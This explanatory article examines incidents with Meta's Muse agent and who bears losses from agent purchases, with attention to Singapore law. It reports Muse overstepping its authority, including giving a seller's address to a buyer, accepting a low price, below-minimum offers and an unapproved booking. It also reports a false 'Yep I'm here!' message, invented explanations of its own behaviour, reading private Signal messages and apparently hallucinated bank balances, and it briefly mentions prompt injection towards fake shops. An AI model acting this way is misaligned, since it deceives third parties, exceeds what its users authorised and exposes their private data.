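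A buyer then asked about the keyboard. Muse bargained with him, agreed to what Robb later called "a lowball price", and gave him the address when he asked for it. The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*.

*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the report Muse sent Robb late that night. The buyer had reached the building at about 9.15pm and messaged several times, but nobody came down. At 9.27pm Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9.38pm without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating.

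Muse had also apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and suggested another day for the pickup, apparently before consulting Robb. Robb told it never to agree to a pickup again without checking with him. He and the buyer eventually made amends.

Much of this timeline comes from Muse, and a language model can invent an explanation of its own behaviour. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) concluded in *Muse privacy and trust* that Muse had done so in a separate dispute over a user's private messages. In Robb's case, however, the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported that the buyer waited about 20 minutes, close to the 23 minutes in Muse's account. The events are therefore fairly clear, but Muse's account is weaker evidence of why they happened.

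### What Robb had allowed

Robb had allowed Muse to answer messages and had given it the address himself. He says he expected it to check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

His complaint depends on the difference between having information and having the authority to act on it. Someone looking after a friend's flat knows the address but would still call the friend before inviting a stranger round. Muse needed the seller's address at some point because a buyer has to know where to go, but that didn't settle who should receive it or when. In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, published on the security company Malwarebytes' blog, Arntz (2026) warned that an agent allowed to send automatic replies may act as if it could also reveal private details or arrange a meeting.

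Replying to a buyer can involve several decisions of this kind. A careful seller might give out an address only after settling the price and the time, and only if the buyer seems genuine. The right price depends on how quickly the seller wants to sell, and the right time on when somebody will be home. People often make these decisions so quickly that they don't notice them, which makes it easy to delegate them all to an agent with a single permission.

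Robb could have authorised Muse to choose the price and the time, but the message "Yep I'm here!" would have been false whatever Robb had authorised. Muse called it an "auto-reply", which could mean that the software sent a prepared line or that the model wrote a new one. If the model wrote it, the message was a hallucination, and the buyer acted on it by waiting another 11 minutes.

Replying truthfully that Robb was out would also have been risky, because it would have told a stranger outside his building that his home might be empty. Muse's safest option would have been to say it needed to check and then message Robb.

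### Meta's explanation

David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, responded on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb disputed that this had happened in his case, saying that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived.

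Outsiders couldn't yet tell who was right. Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that the screenshots didn't show whether Muse had overstepped a permission or used one Robb had already given.

By mid-October, the two sides largely agreed on the cause. Robb had learned that the disclosure resulted from his "always allow" permissions, according to the Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips (2026), *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. An updated version of the report explained that the address was part of a template Muse used to answer prospective buyers. Singleton concluded that there had been "no breach of privacy controls".

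That is probably correct in a narrow sense. Robb's permission covered Marketplace replies, so Sentinel did not need to ask him about them. But this is a limited defence, because the controls enforced a choice he had misunderstood.

Meta has some defence, since "Allow Always" is a fairly plain phrase and Robb had entered the address for Muse to use with buyers. But the permission he gave was for replies to messages, and Meta advertises Muse as an agent that checks before sensitive actions. Most people would consider inviting a stranger to their home at night more sensitive than many purchases. Meta's examples also leave an odd gap, since Muse is supposed to ask before it spends a user's money but could agree to sell the user's property at a low price without asking.

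Robb's argument is stronger. He reviews technology for a living, and if he misread the permission, many other people will too.

Robb says Meta intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer. This should help people who read it carefully, but the permission would still be broad. It would be more useful to let Muse answer questions about a keyboard freely but require it to ask before sending the address to each new buyer. That would add about one approval request to a typical sale, which is worthwhile because the seller would know that someone is coming.

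Until Meta offers something like this, users can narrow the task themselves. Arntz advised people who only want help wording replies to leave automatic sending off, and people who want an agent to manage a listing to use a public meeting place. The second suggestion is especially effective because Muse can't give a buyer a home address it doesn't have, however it behaves.

### Instructions in chat and enforced settings

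Robb told Muse in chat never to agree to a pickup without checking. There is no good evidence that Muse gave out his address again afterwards. In his first post, Robb said it had told "people" his address, which might mean more than one buyer, but the later accounts describe only one. Grantham-Philips, who reported on an interview with Robb in October, described no second disclosure.

An instruction in chat protects the user less than it appears to. It becomes part of the text that the model reads before choosing its next step, along with the buyer's messages and the rest of the record. The model has to recognise when the instruction applies. If a buyer writes, "I'm nearby, could I grab it in ten minutes?", the model must recognise that saying yes would count as agreeing to a pickup. It will usually get this right, but a long conversation or a persistent buyer can make a mistake more likely.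 The software may also shorten an old conversation to save space and lose the instruction.

An enforced setting works outside the model. If Muse has no permission to send Marketplace messages, Sentinel can block them all, and a pushy buyer can't persuade Sentinel to let one through.

In another of Robb's listings, Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum price he had set. Meta acknowledged the error to the Associated Press but offered no further comment. Grantham-Philips presented it as a failure to follow Robb's instructions, which suggests that the model was supposed to remember the minimum and no other software enforced it. Broad permission can't explain this mistake, because Robb had specified his minimum.

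Software could enforce some of these limits quite easily. If a site has a button for accepting an offer, a program can compare the price with the seller's minimum before letting the agent press it. A program can also hold any message that contains the seller's exact address until the seller approves it. Ordinary conversation is harder to check. A filter that looks for digits would miss "I could let it go for two-fifty", and one that looks for the address would miss directions to the grey tower opposite the station. No simple filter could have detected that "Yep I'm here!" was false.

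Enforced settings also have a weakness, because they apply even when the user doesn't understand them. "Allow Always", for example, worked exactly as Meta built it. A sensible approach is to use settings for anything where a mistake would be serious, such as who can learn the user's address, and chat instructions for preferences such as a polite tone. Robb eventually took the most reliable option and disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He still expects agents to improve, would consider reconnecting Muse, and has been testing a rival, Grok Bot.

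### The buyer's side

The buyer had not agreed to any of this. Muse sent its messages from Robb's account, and one of them, "Yep I'm here!", used the first person. The reports on the sale don't mention a label identifying the writer as an AI, and Meta doesn't appear to have published a rule requiring Muse to identify itself to people it messages for a user. The buyer gave the negative rating to Robb, and it harmed Robb's reputation just as much whether or not the buyer suspected that software had written the messages.

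Online businesses have raised related concerns. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by early October Meta was trying to reassure them about how Muse uses websites and communicates online. A company can block agents or negotiate with Meta over how they behave, but a person buying a second-hand keyboard has much less power and may not realise there is anything to ask about.

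A label would probably have helped. A buyer who knew he was dealing with an agent could have asked for confirmation from Robb himself before driving for half an hour. He would also have had reason to doubt "Yep I'm here!", because a message from software on a server is very poor evidence that anyone is in the building.

There is a strong case for telling buyers they are dealing with an agent before they travel to meet a stranger, because without a label they risk a wasted journey. Sellers might object that some buyers would respond to a label by bargaining harder or trying to trick the agent into a lower price. That is a real drawback, but it falls on the person who chose to use the agent.

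### How common this might be

One case isn't enough to estimate how often Muse gives out users' home addresses. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA. If this happened to one user in 100,000, it would affect more than 100 people. Nobody outside Meta knows the real figure, or even how many of those users have sold anything through Muse.

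Publicity could make the problem look more or less common than it is. Robb makes his living online and knew how to tell the story, while thousands of uneventful sales would have attracted no attention. But someone with no audience might have had the same experience and just deleted the app. Singleton referred to similar reports, which suggests that Robb wasn't the first to complain, but didn't say how many there were or describe them.

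The parts of the incident also differ in how likely they are to recur. If Meta is right that no control failed, anyone who put a home address in the reply template and chose "Allow Always" risked disclosing it to every buyer who asked. The false reply and the wrong minimum price look more like errors by the model, and two errors are too few to estimate how often it makes them.

### Whether it could have happened in Singapore

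It isn't clear that Singapore users could give Muse the same job on launch day. The early partners that CNA named were shopping and travel companies. Three weeks after launch, DANAMIC's list of accounts that people could connect included Instagram but not Facebook Marketplace. Muse may still have been able to do the job, because it can also use websites through its browser, and Meta owns Marketplace. No report of a similar incident in Singapore had surfaced by early December.

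The same risk could arise on Carousell, a popular local site for second-hand goods, or on any service where an agent answers strangers on its user's behalf. Robb said he lives in a building with security, and the buyer never got past the entrance. Most people in Singapore live in public housing blocks, where a visitor with the full address can usually take the lift straight to the front door. Many Singaporeans avoid the problem by handing over second-hand goods at an MRT station, and a seller who uses Muse would be safer giving it only the station's name.

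## Private messages and bank balances that surfaced in Muse

Matt Robb had typed his address into Muse himself, but other users have complained that Muse had information they had never given it. In late September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the American business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read private messages on his Mac. In November, Reuters reported that Muse had reminded a Meta employee about an encrypted chat and given another employee bank balances that didn't seem to be his.

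### The columnist's messages

Aten's complaint concerned Messages, Apple's texting app. Reports differ on whether he had refused access or never agreed to it. According to AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026), Muse uploaded old and new messages to Meta's cloud even though he had told it not to. Europa Press' *Un usuario de Mac denuncia que Muse de Meta leyó sus mensajes* (2026) ("A Mac user complains that Meta's Muse read his messages") and Freedom of the Press Foundation said Muse read his messages without explicit permission. Meta's controls failed if Muse ignored a refusal, but if Aten never refused, Muse may have used a broad permission he had given for another purpose.

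Meta denied that Muse had read anything without his consent. Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, wrote on X that the Mac app can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and Muse's connector for Messages, according to a translation on the Ukrainian site Internetua. Full Disk Access is a Mac setting that lets an app open other apps' files.

Reece tested part of this on his own computer with a Mac app he makes. Like Muse, it runs outside Apple's sandbox, which confines many apps to their own files. He added code to open the database where Messages keeps its history, and macOS refused because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. He then tried to reach the file by having the app control Terminal, a program for typing commands. macOS asked him to confirm this, and he thought Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

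These tests make it unlikely that Muse secretly opened the database, but they don't cover the possibility that it read the text in the Messages window. Reuters' testers later got Muse to read Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in roughly this way on an Apple laptop, without using a connector. An open Messages window shouldn't be much harder to read than an open Signal window, so Stone's claim looks too strong. However, nobody has shown that Muse did this on Aten's Mac. This explanation also fits poorly with the report that Muse took old messages, because it would have had to scroll back through his conversations to find them.

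Muse's own explanation doesn't help settle the question. Muse first told Aten that it had been reading his notifications. Reece considered this a hallucination, while TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission* called it a lie in its headline. The permissions on Aten's Mac that day and Muse's activity record would be much better evidence, and without them it is still unclear what happened.

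### The Reuters investigation

The next complaints came from inside Meta. For the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions Muse had taken since its launch. Many came from a group where employees report problems to the team building the agent. Reuters published the investigation on 18 November, three weeks after Muse reached Singapore and too late to inform the launch coverage there. It doesn't document any cases in Singapore.

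One employee wrote that Muse on her personal phone had reminded her to answer a Signal message from her sister. She called this "an extreme privacy violation" and said she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague had had similar surprises about apps he hadn't connected. He replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

Reuters told staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, about her post and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. It retrieved the text on an Android phone and an Apple laptop but not on an iPhone, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*.

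The tests are good evidence that Muse could read Signal messages. Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp, so its staff weren't neutral testers, but Reuters and AI Now also took part, and Meta explained the permissions involved without denying that Muse could read the messages. The tests are weaker evidence of how often Muse brings up private messages unasked, because the testers asked for the messages and the employee hadn't.

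### Why this did not break Signal's encryption

Signal uses end-to-end encryption. The sister's phone scrambles her message with keys that only the two women's phones hold, so Signal's servers can pass it on but cannot read it. The employee's phone then unscrambles it so that she can read it. After that, the message is ordinary text on her phone, and the phone's other settings determine which software can see it.

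On Android, a Signal notification normally shows the sender's name and some of the message. Android gives a copy of each notification to any app that has notification access. Muse had this access in the tests, so it could read that text without opening Signal or knowing any of its encryption keys. Bot Mutiny's *Muse reached Signal text through device permissions* (2026) noted that the tests don't establish that Muse broke the encryption.

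On the Apple laptop, Muse combined accessibility access with the ability to take screenshots. Apple provides accessibility access so that people with disabilities can use their computers in other ways. A screen reader for a blind person, for instance, has to find the text and buttons in every app's window. With both, software can capture much of what a person at the laptop would see.

The iPhone's operating system, iOS, gives ordinary apps no general way to read one another's notifications, which probably explains why Muse failed on the iPhone. Bot Mutiny cautioned that this result applies to the testers' setup and may not hold on every future device or version.

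The encryption held, but that won't reassure someone whose messages Muse has read. Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument in August over a tool that lets ChatGPT search Apple's Messages. A critic named Walsh accepted that "perfect mathematics hasn't been broken", but compared giving ChatGPT this access to installing spyware. The comparison goes too far if the user knowingly turned the access on. It fits better for the Meta employee, who didn't know that Muse could read her messages, and for her sister, who had no say.

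OpenAI responded that ChatGPT opens Messages only when the user specifically asks for information from their messages. A rule like this would have prevented the Signal reminder, since the employee hadn't asked for anything. Meta would find it difficult to adopt the rule everywhere, because unprompted suggestions are part of Muse's appeal, but it could limit them to accounts that people have deliberately connected.

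### Device permissions compared with connectors

A connector covers one account, but a device permission gives Muse access to a function of the phone or computer that many apps use, such as showing notifications. Muse can therefore reach an app that its user never connected.

| | Connector | Notification access on Android | Accessibility and screenshots on a Mac |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What Muse can reach** | One linked account, such as Gmail | Notifications from all apps, unless the user excludes some | Text and images in other apps' windows |
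| **How far back it goes** | Often years | Mostly new notifications | Anything Muse can bring up on the screen |
| **Where the user allows it** | In Muse | In Android's settings | In macOS's settings |
| **Limits on a task or period** | Available for some services | None within the permission | None within the permission |

The connector exposes more of each account than notification access does, since a notification may contain only the first lines of a new message. But people can see which accounts they have linked. With notification access, Muse may be able to read messages from an app the user installs months later, without asking again.

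A user who sees only Gmail and Google Calendar in Muse's list of connectors could reasonably conclude that Muse can't read Signal. Meta gives each user a separate machine, but this doesn't help because the text comes from the user's own phone or laptop.

Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. Meta also said, according to Ma (2026) in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, that Android users have to opt in to notification access, which is a general Android feature. It said Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

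The tests broadly support this, because Muse used permissions that the testers had granted during setup. It is harder to reconcile with the case of the employee who found notification access on by default. Android normally requires people to turn this access on themselves, so he may have agreed to it during setup and forgotten, or his version may have worked differently.

Even if Meta is right about the opt-in, people can agree to notification access without knowing that it lets Muse read their Signal messages. Paul wrote that Muse used the permissions "in ways a user might not anticipate", and Meta's own employees hadn't anticipated them. Robb had a similar problem with "Allow Always", although that permission named the service it covered. If people are to decide how much access Muse gets, as Meta promises, Meta needs to tell them during setup that Muse will be able to read messages from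 Signal, WhatsApp and most other apps on the phone.

### Bank balances and other people's errands

Some of the other posts are harder to explain. In early November an employee was using Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing when it added, "BTW, two bank updates". It gave balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab, two American financial companies. He wrote that he had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and was afraid it was sending him somebody else's information.

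Other employees received messages about childcare and career advice they hadn't asked for, and about products they hadn't ordered. In one case Muse offered to message a seller about a coffee table. The employee said this was "not my conversation", according to Constantin. Ma reported that the exchange raised concern about a "possible cross-account context leak".

If the messages and bank balances were real, Muse had put one person's private information into another person's conversation, and the person whose information it was would probably never find out. Muse may instead have made the messages up. Reuters couldn't establish which was true.

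### A leak or a hallucination

In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that Muse appeared to be hallucinating messages in response. He wrote that these messages "unfortunately bias towards the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. In other cases, Muse had given people updates on their Bitcoin balances.

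This is plausible. A prompt to send the user something useful works well if the record contains a flight tomorrow or an unanswered email. If the record contains only tide times, the model may still produce the kind of update a personal assistant might send, and a bank balance is an obvious choice. The exact cents don't show that the figures were real, because a model can write $2,722.58 as easily as "about $2,700".

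A leak is also plausible, because the language model runs outside the users' separate VMs, and a software fault there could attach the wrong person's data to a request. OpenAI had a similar fault in March 2023, when ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Meta's isolation has also had serious flaws, including the one that engineers were rushing to fix before the launch, according to Koebler.

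The topics give some support to the hallucination explanation. A leak would presumably expose a fairly random sample of what people use Muse for, and most of it would be dull. An excess of bank and Bitcoin balances fits better with a model that tends to invent alarming updates. But employees are more likely to report a stranger's bank balance than a stranger's grocery list, so the posts may exaggerate the pattern. The coffee table and the childcare request are also the sort of ordinary errands a leak would expose.

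Meta could probably settle most cases by checking the text the model received just before it wrote the message. If the two balances were in that text, the model didn't invent them, and engineers could trace where they came from. If they weren't, hallucination would be much more likely. Aten's case suggests that asking Muse where it got the figures would be almost useless.

Meta could also check whether any user had those two balances at the time. Suppose balances are spread evenly between zero and $10,000, which gives a million possible values to the cent. Among a million users with a Capital One account, about one would have exactly $2,722.58 by chance. The probability that any of them had both balances would be about one in a million. Real balances aren't spread evenly, but a match on both would still be very strong evidence of a leak. Finding no match would be weaker evidence against one,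 because Meta can search only the data it holds.

Engineers could test for leaks without using anyone's real finances. They could create a few hundred test accounts, put a unique invented fact in each one, such as the name of a non-existent dentist, and check whether any of those facts appear in other accounts. They could also run Muse's between-session prompts on a system that holds no user data. Any bank balance that appeared there would have to come from the model.

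Muse could also produce real private information without having just received it, because language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default. One user's bank balance could therefore reach a stranger through training. This is unlikely for a figure that appeared only once in a vast amount of text, but checking the model's input still wouldn't completely rule out a disclosure.

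Roberts told Reuters that many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them, which leaves some messages unexplained. Ma's article went further and called the random messages confirmed hallucinations, but it gave no evidence beyond Meta's explanation. Hallucination seems the likelier cause of the bank balances, because the prompts had a known problem and no owner of the balances has been identified, but Meta hasn't published the records that would confirm it.

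A hallucinated balance is still a problem for the person who receives it. They might believe they have $2,700 and spend money they don't have, or they might recognise the figure as false and start to doubt the reminders that are true.

### Isolated incidents and staff versions

Roberts also called the examples "isolated incidents", which could be true of the strange messages. Two dozen posts is few for an app with more than 10 million downloads, but they all came from Meta employees, who make up a tiny share of its users. Meta hasn't said how many employees use Muse or how many such messages it has found among the public, so nobody outside the company can calculate how common they are.

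The description doesn't fit the Signal messages well. Testers reproduced the access on two kinds of device by asking Muse for it, which suggests it was a normal result of how Muse used its permissions. Paul wrote that the tests indicated the issue was ongoing and could be affecting other people.

Meta also told the technology site TechCrunch by email that its employees have different versions of Muse from the public, so they often see features and behaviour that aren't available elsewhere. It said their testing is meant to collect feedback so that Meta can add safeguards and improve its products. Сизов (2026) quoted the email in Ukrainian in *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* ("Meta Muse mixes up conversations and may disclose personal data").

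That is a reasonable point about the bank balances, since a company should want its employees to find such problems first, and a faulty prompt might have been tested only among staff. It is a poor answer about Signal, because staff at Signal and AI Now were presumably using the public version.

Constantin reported that, according to an employee, Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If the booking was real, hallucination can't fully explain it, and Muse failed to get the approval that Meta says it needs for a purchase. But the reports give no details of what the employee had authorised beforehand, so this is much weaker evidence than the Signal tests.

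### Changes by Apple and Signal

Apple changed its operating system in the week of the Reuters report to give people more control over how agents use their data. Paul reported that the change followed Aten's accusation, though it doesn't confirm Aten's account. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple said the update restricted the accessibility route on Macs and added permissions specifically for agents.

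Separate permissions make sense because a screen reader and an agent need similar access for very different purposes. A blind person's screen reader has to work in every app, including Signal, so Apple couldn't simply remove that access. With a separate setting, a Mac user can deny an agent access without affecting the tools that disabled people rely on. The update doesn't help people who haven't installed it, and it doesn't cover Android phones.

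Signal made its own change on 20 November, blocking Apple's and Google's operating systems by default from taking screenshots of messages to feed their AI assistants (Starks, 2026, *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*). The block applies on iOS 27, and on Android when Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Signal Restricts Screenshots to Block OS AI Agents*). Signal had used a similar block against Microsoft's Recall feature on Windows 11 the year before.

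The new block mainly concerns assistants built into the phone. It wouldn't have stopped Muse in the Android test, where the agent read notifications and didn't need a screenshot. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the block "incomplete" because agents may still reach content through the files on a device. Users can turn the block off, but Signal warns that doing so may expose their contacts' messages as well as their own.

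### Android phones in Singapore

The Signal finding is relevant to users in Singapore even without a local case, because notification access works in much the same way on Android phones there as in the United States. The problem probably extends beyond Signal. Many more Singaporeans use WhatsApp, which also shows messages in notifications. WhatsApp's encryption is meant to keep even Meta from reading personal chats, but if Muse copied a message from a notification, the text would go to a cloud machine that Meta can currently access. This is an inference from how Android works, since Reuters' published tests concerned Signal.

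People can check whether Muse has this access under notification access in Android's settings. Turning it off stops Muse from reading messages this way, but also stops any reminders that depend on it. To keep the reminders, people can exclude particular apps on newer versions of Android, or set Signal to hide the sender's name and the message text in its notifications. The Signal setting also hides the text from other apps that read notifications and from anyone who glances at the phone.

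## Payments, shopping accounts and who bears a loss

If Muse buys the wrong thing and the user has approved the payment, the user will probably bear the loss unless the seller agrees to a refund. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the American payments company Stripe. Link hides the user's card number from Muse, which makes theft of the number much less likely. Link gives little protection against a bad purchase, especially in Singapore, where the free insurance Meta advertised with Muse doesn't seem to apply.

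### How Muse pays

The user first signs in to Link, adds a card and sets up a passkey, a login that the phone unlocks with a face or fingerprint. According to the FAQ published by Link, a purchase then goes as follows:

1. The user tells Muse what to buy. Muse finds the item, adds it to the shop's basket and goes to the checkout.
2. Muse sends Link a "spend request", which states the most it may spend.
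3. The user approves or refuses the request with a face or fingerprint. Link doesn't accept a password here.
4. Link reserves the amount on the user's own card and gives Muse a card number that works once.
5. Muse enters that number at the checkout, and Link charges the user's card the final price.

At more than a million businesses that accept Link directly, Muse pays with the method the user has saved in Link instead of the one-time card, according to Stripe's announcement of the arrangement. Muse doesn't see the full card number in either case.

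The user's approval in step 3 covers only the amount. Link warns in its FAQ that users are responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them. If someone approves $120 for a pair of running shoes and Muse orders the wrong pair at the same price, Link treats the payment as approved. Meta separately promises that Muse will ask the user before a purchase. That request may show more, such as the item and the shop, but Meta's launch post didn't specify which details it must include.

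Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), users may lose the rewards and benefits of their own card when Link creates a separate one-time card for a purchase, even if nothing goes wrong. Many Singaporeans choose a credit card for its air miles, and some cards include travel insurance if the holder uses them to pay for the flight, so a user who lets Muse book the flight could lose both.

### What works in Singapore

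Stripe's September announcement covered only American consumers, and its more general pages are inconsistent about whether the agent wallet is available in Singapore. Link's FAQ lists it as available to people who created their accounts in the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet*, a page for software developers, limits agent payments to American and Canadian customers. The FAQ is probably more up to date, since Link had good reason to add Japan and Singapore when Muse launched there in October. However, the Singapore launch coverage didn't describe anyone completing a purchase this way.

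Eligibility depends on where the user first opened a Link account, and changing the address later doesn't affect it. Someone who opened an account in London and then moved to Singapore would need a new one. Link warns that some cards that work in its ordinary checkout won't work for an agent.

The insurance is a clearer case. Meta announced Muse as the first AI agent covered by Link's purchase protections. Link's *What’s covered with protections?* gives these limits for each claim on a Muse purchase:

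| Protection | Limit per claim |
|---|---|
| Damage, loss and theft | US$500 |
| Price drops | US$500 |
| Cost of returning an item | US$250 |
| Refund guarantee | US$1,000 |

Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) and Link's *What are purchase protections?* both restrict eligibility to US residents. However, Link's page listing the limits describes the protections as available "wherever Muse is available". Link may have written that when Muse was available only in the United States, which would have made it accurate at the time. Because the formal terms define the cover, it is safer for Singapore users to assume they don't have it.

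Link's own promise to cover unauthorised transactions also applies only to American consumers. The April version of Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) limited it further, to debit cards and bank accounts from American banks.

Purchases through Grab, ShopBack, Shopee and Lazada may not involve Link at all. Neither Koh's report nor the others from the launch explained how Muse would pay in these apps. Most people already store a card or balance in such apps. If Muse orders groceries through Grab and Grab charges the stored card, the one-time card is not used, and the user would take a payment complaint to Grab. A ShopBack purchase also involves another company, since ShopBack gives cashback on purchases from other shops.

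Until Meta explains this, users can limit the risk by checking which payment method an app will charge before they connect it. Someone who leaves only a $50 wallet balance in the app can lose at most $50 if automatic top-ups are off.

### Card theft, wrong purchases and scams

The one-time card works best against the theft of card numbers. If a criminal breaks into a shop's database a month after Muse has bought a kettle there, the stolen number no longer works, and the user doesn't have to cancel their real card. A thief could still use the user's money by breaking into the Link account itself or into a shopping app with a stored card.

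The card is much less useful when Muse makes a mistake. It should stop Muse from turning a $120 order into a $1,200 one, because the user approved only the smaller amount. But if Muse orders the wrong shoe size, or buys the right shoe from a seller that doesn't accept returns, the price is the same and the payment goes through.

A scam falls somewhere between the two. If Muse searches for concert tickets and finds a convincing fake shop, the user may approve the purchase because the price looks reasonable. The scammer receives the money but can't charge the one-time card again. This helps because many fake shops exist to collect card numbers, but it doesn't recover the first payment.

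A prompt injection could also steer Muse towards the fake shop. Sentinel might then prompt the user to approve the kind of purchase they had requested. There is no good evidence yet on whether Muse buys from fake shops more often than people do.

Wrong purchases and scams can therefore get through if the user approves requests reflexively, a danger that Meta's executives acknowledged to Axios.

### Why some companies block agents

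Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and the American railway Amtrak block outside agents, according to Koh. She attributed the wider trend to security worries and commercial conflicts of interest, but didn't give each company's reasons separately.

The security worry is reasonable. Criminals also use software to log in to other people's accounts, and a company can't easily tell a customer's agent from a thief's. Agents can also make mistakes faster than any human customer could. Banks have especially good reason to be cautious, because money sent to the wrong account is often hard to recover.

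The best-documented case is Amazon, which blocked Muse in September after asking Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. He also described the dispute as part of a larger fight over who will control the customer relationship when agents buy things.

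Amazon has a lot to lose in that dispute. It sells advertising in its search results and suggests other products while people browse. If Muse goes straight to one item, the customer sees neither, and Meta learns what that person wants to buy. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant. It would therefore have reason to block Muse even if Muse were perfectly safe, though its security concerns may still be valid.

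The other three companies have plausible commercial motives too. JPMorgan has negotiated fees with companies that pass its customers' account data to other apps, so it benefits from controlling who can access accounts. Delta and Amtrak can sell seat upgrades and promote their loyalty schemes to people who book directly, but an agent told to find the cheapest fare will probably ignore both.

Walmart has taken a more open approach. Koh reported that customers will soon be able to create an agent profile inside their Walmart account, which keeps the agent's purchases separate from their own. This would make it easier to tell whether Muse or a family member ordered the wrong television. It would also let Walmart apply stricter checks to agents without inconveniencing human shoppers. Separate profiles seem better for customers than a complete block, provided the agent stays within its own profile,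 but they don't settle who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong item.

No Singapore bank was on Koh's list, and the country's three largest, DBS, OCBC and UOB, don't appear to have published a position on Muse. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates them, proposed guidelines in November 2025 on how financial institutions should manage the risks of AI, including agents. Those proposals cover the AI that banks use themselves and don't address whether a bank should admit a customer's agent.

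### What the companies' terms say about mistakes

Paul reported in November that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. In *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability*, written for Politico, Bambridge (2026) compared the British and American terms and found that Meta will be responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain.

Meta changed the British terms during talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition and consumer regulator, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA didn't give details of the changed clauses. Singapore users can't assume they have the same protection, but the British terms show that Meta can run Muse while accepting more of the risk.

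Under Stripe's unusually explicit terms, a user who connects an agent to Link authorises the agent's purchases in advance, including unintended ones and those that result from "bugs, hallucinations and/or misinterpretations". The main exception is a technical failure by Stripe. Users may still have rights under local consumer law that the terms can't remove.

This is fairly reasonable for Stripe, which didn't build Muse and can't see why the agent chose one product over another. Link's help pages tell people to contact the agent's platform if the agent bought the wrong thing. For Muse, that platform is Meta, whose terms put the responsibility back on the user. Meta has a weaker argument than Stripe for doing this because it designed the agent, trained the model and decided what the approval request shows.

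Link offers refunds for some payment problems, including duplicate charges, charges made after the user has disconnected the agent, and charges made without the user's biometric approval. The user has 120 days to ask, and Link pays no more than US$500 per transaction. It does not cover purchases where the agent chose a different product, seller or option from the one the user intended.

### Singapore's rules on payments and scams

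Singapore's payment rules mainly protect people whose money moves without their consent. Under MAS's E-Payments User Protection Guidelines, a payment is unauthorised if someone makes it without the account user's knowledge and consent. For lost or stolen cards, a banking industry code generally limits the cardholder's loss to $100, unless they acted fraudulently, were grossly negligent or failed to report the problem promptly.

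A user who approved a purchase with their fingerprint will find it hard to argue that the purchase was unauthorised. This is less clear if Muse showed them one flight and bought another, because they consented to paying Link that amount but not to buying that ticket. No reported Singapore case has settled whether this kind of approval counts as consent, and a bank would probably cite the fingerprint as evidence that it does.

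Since December 2024, a separate set of rules, the Shared Responsibility Framework, has covered losses from certain phishing scams. In these scams, a criminal poses as a real organisation, captures someone's login details on a fake website and takes their money. If the bank or e-wallet company failed in its anti-scam duties, it bears the loss. If it met them but a telecoms company failed in its own, the telecoms company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

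The framework doesn't cover payments that the victim authorised, so it probably wouldn't help the user who approved a ticket purchase from a fake shop. It is untested whether the framework would apply if Muse itself typed the user's bank login into a phishing site, because MAS wrote it for cases where a person is deceived.

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which leads much of Singapore's AI policy, published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. IMDA advises organisations that deploy agents to limit what the agents can do and to keep humans accountable for them. This supports the argument that Meta should accept some responsibility for Muse. But the framework is voluntary, and consumers can't use it to claim a refund.

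### Quoine v B2C2

Singapore's leading case on contracts made by software is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine left its market short of offers. Quoine's system then began closing other traders' positions automatically, and the only available offers were B2C2's. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for when the program lacked enough data. The trades went through at that price, and Quoine reversed them the next day.

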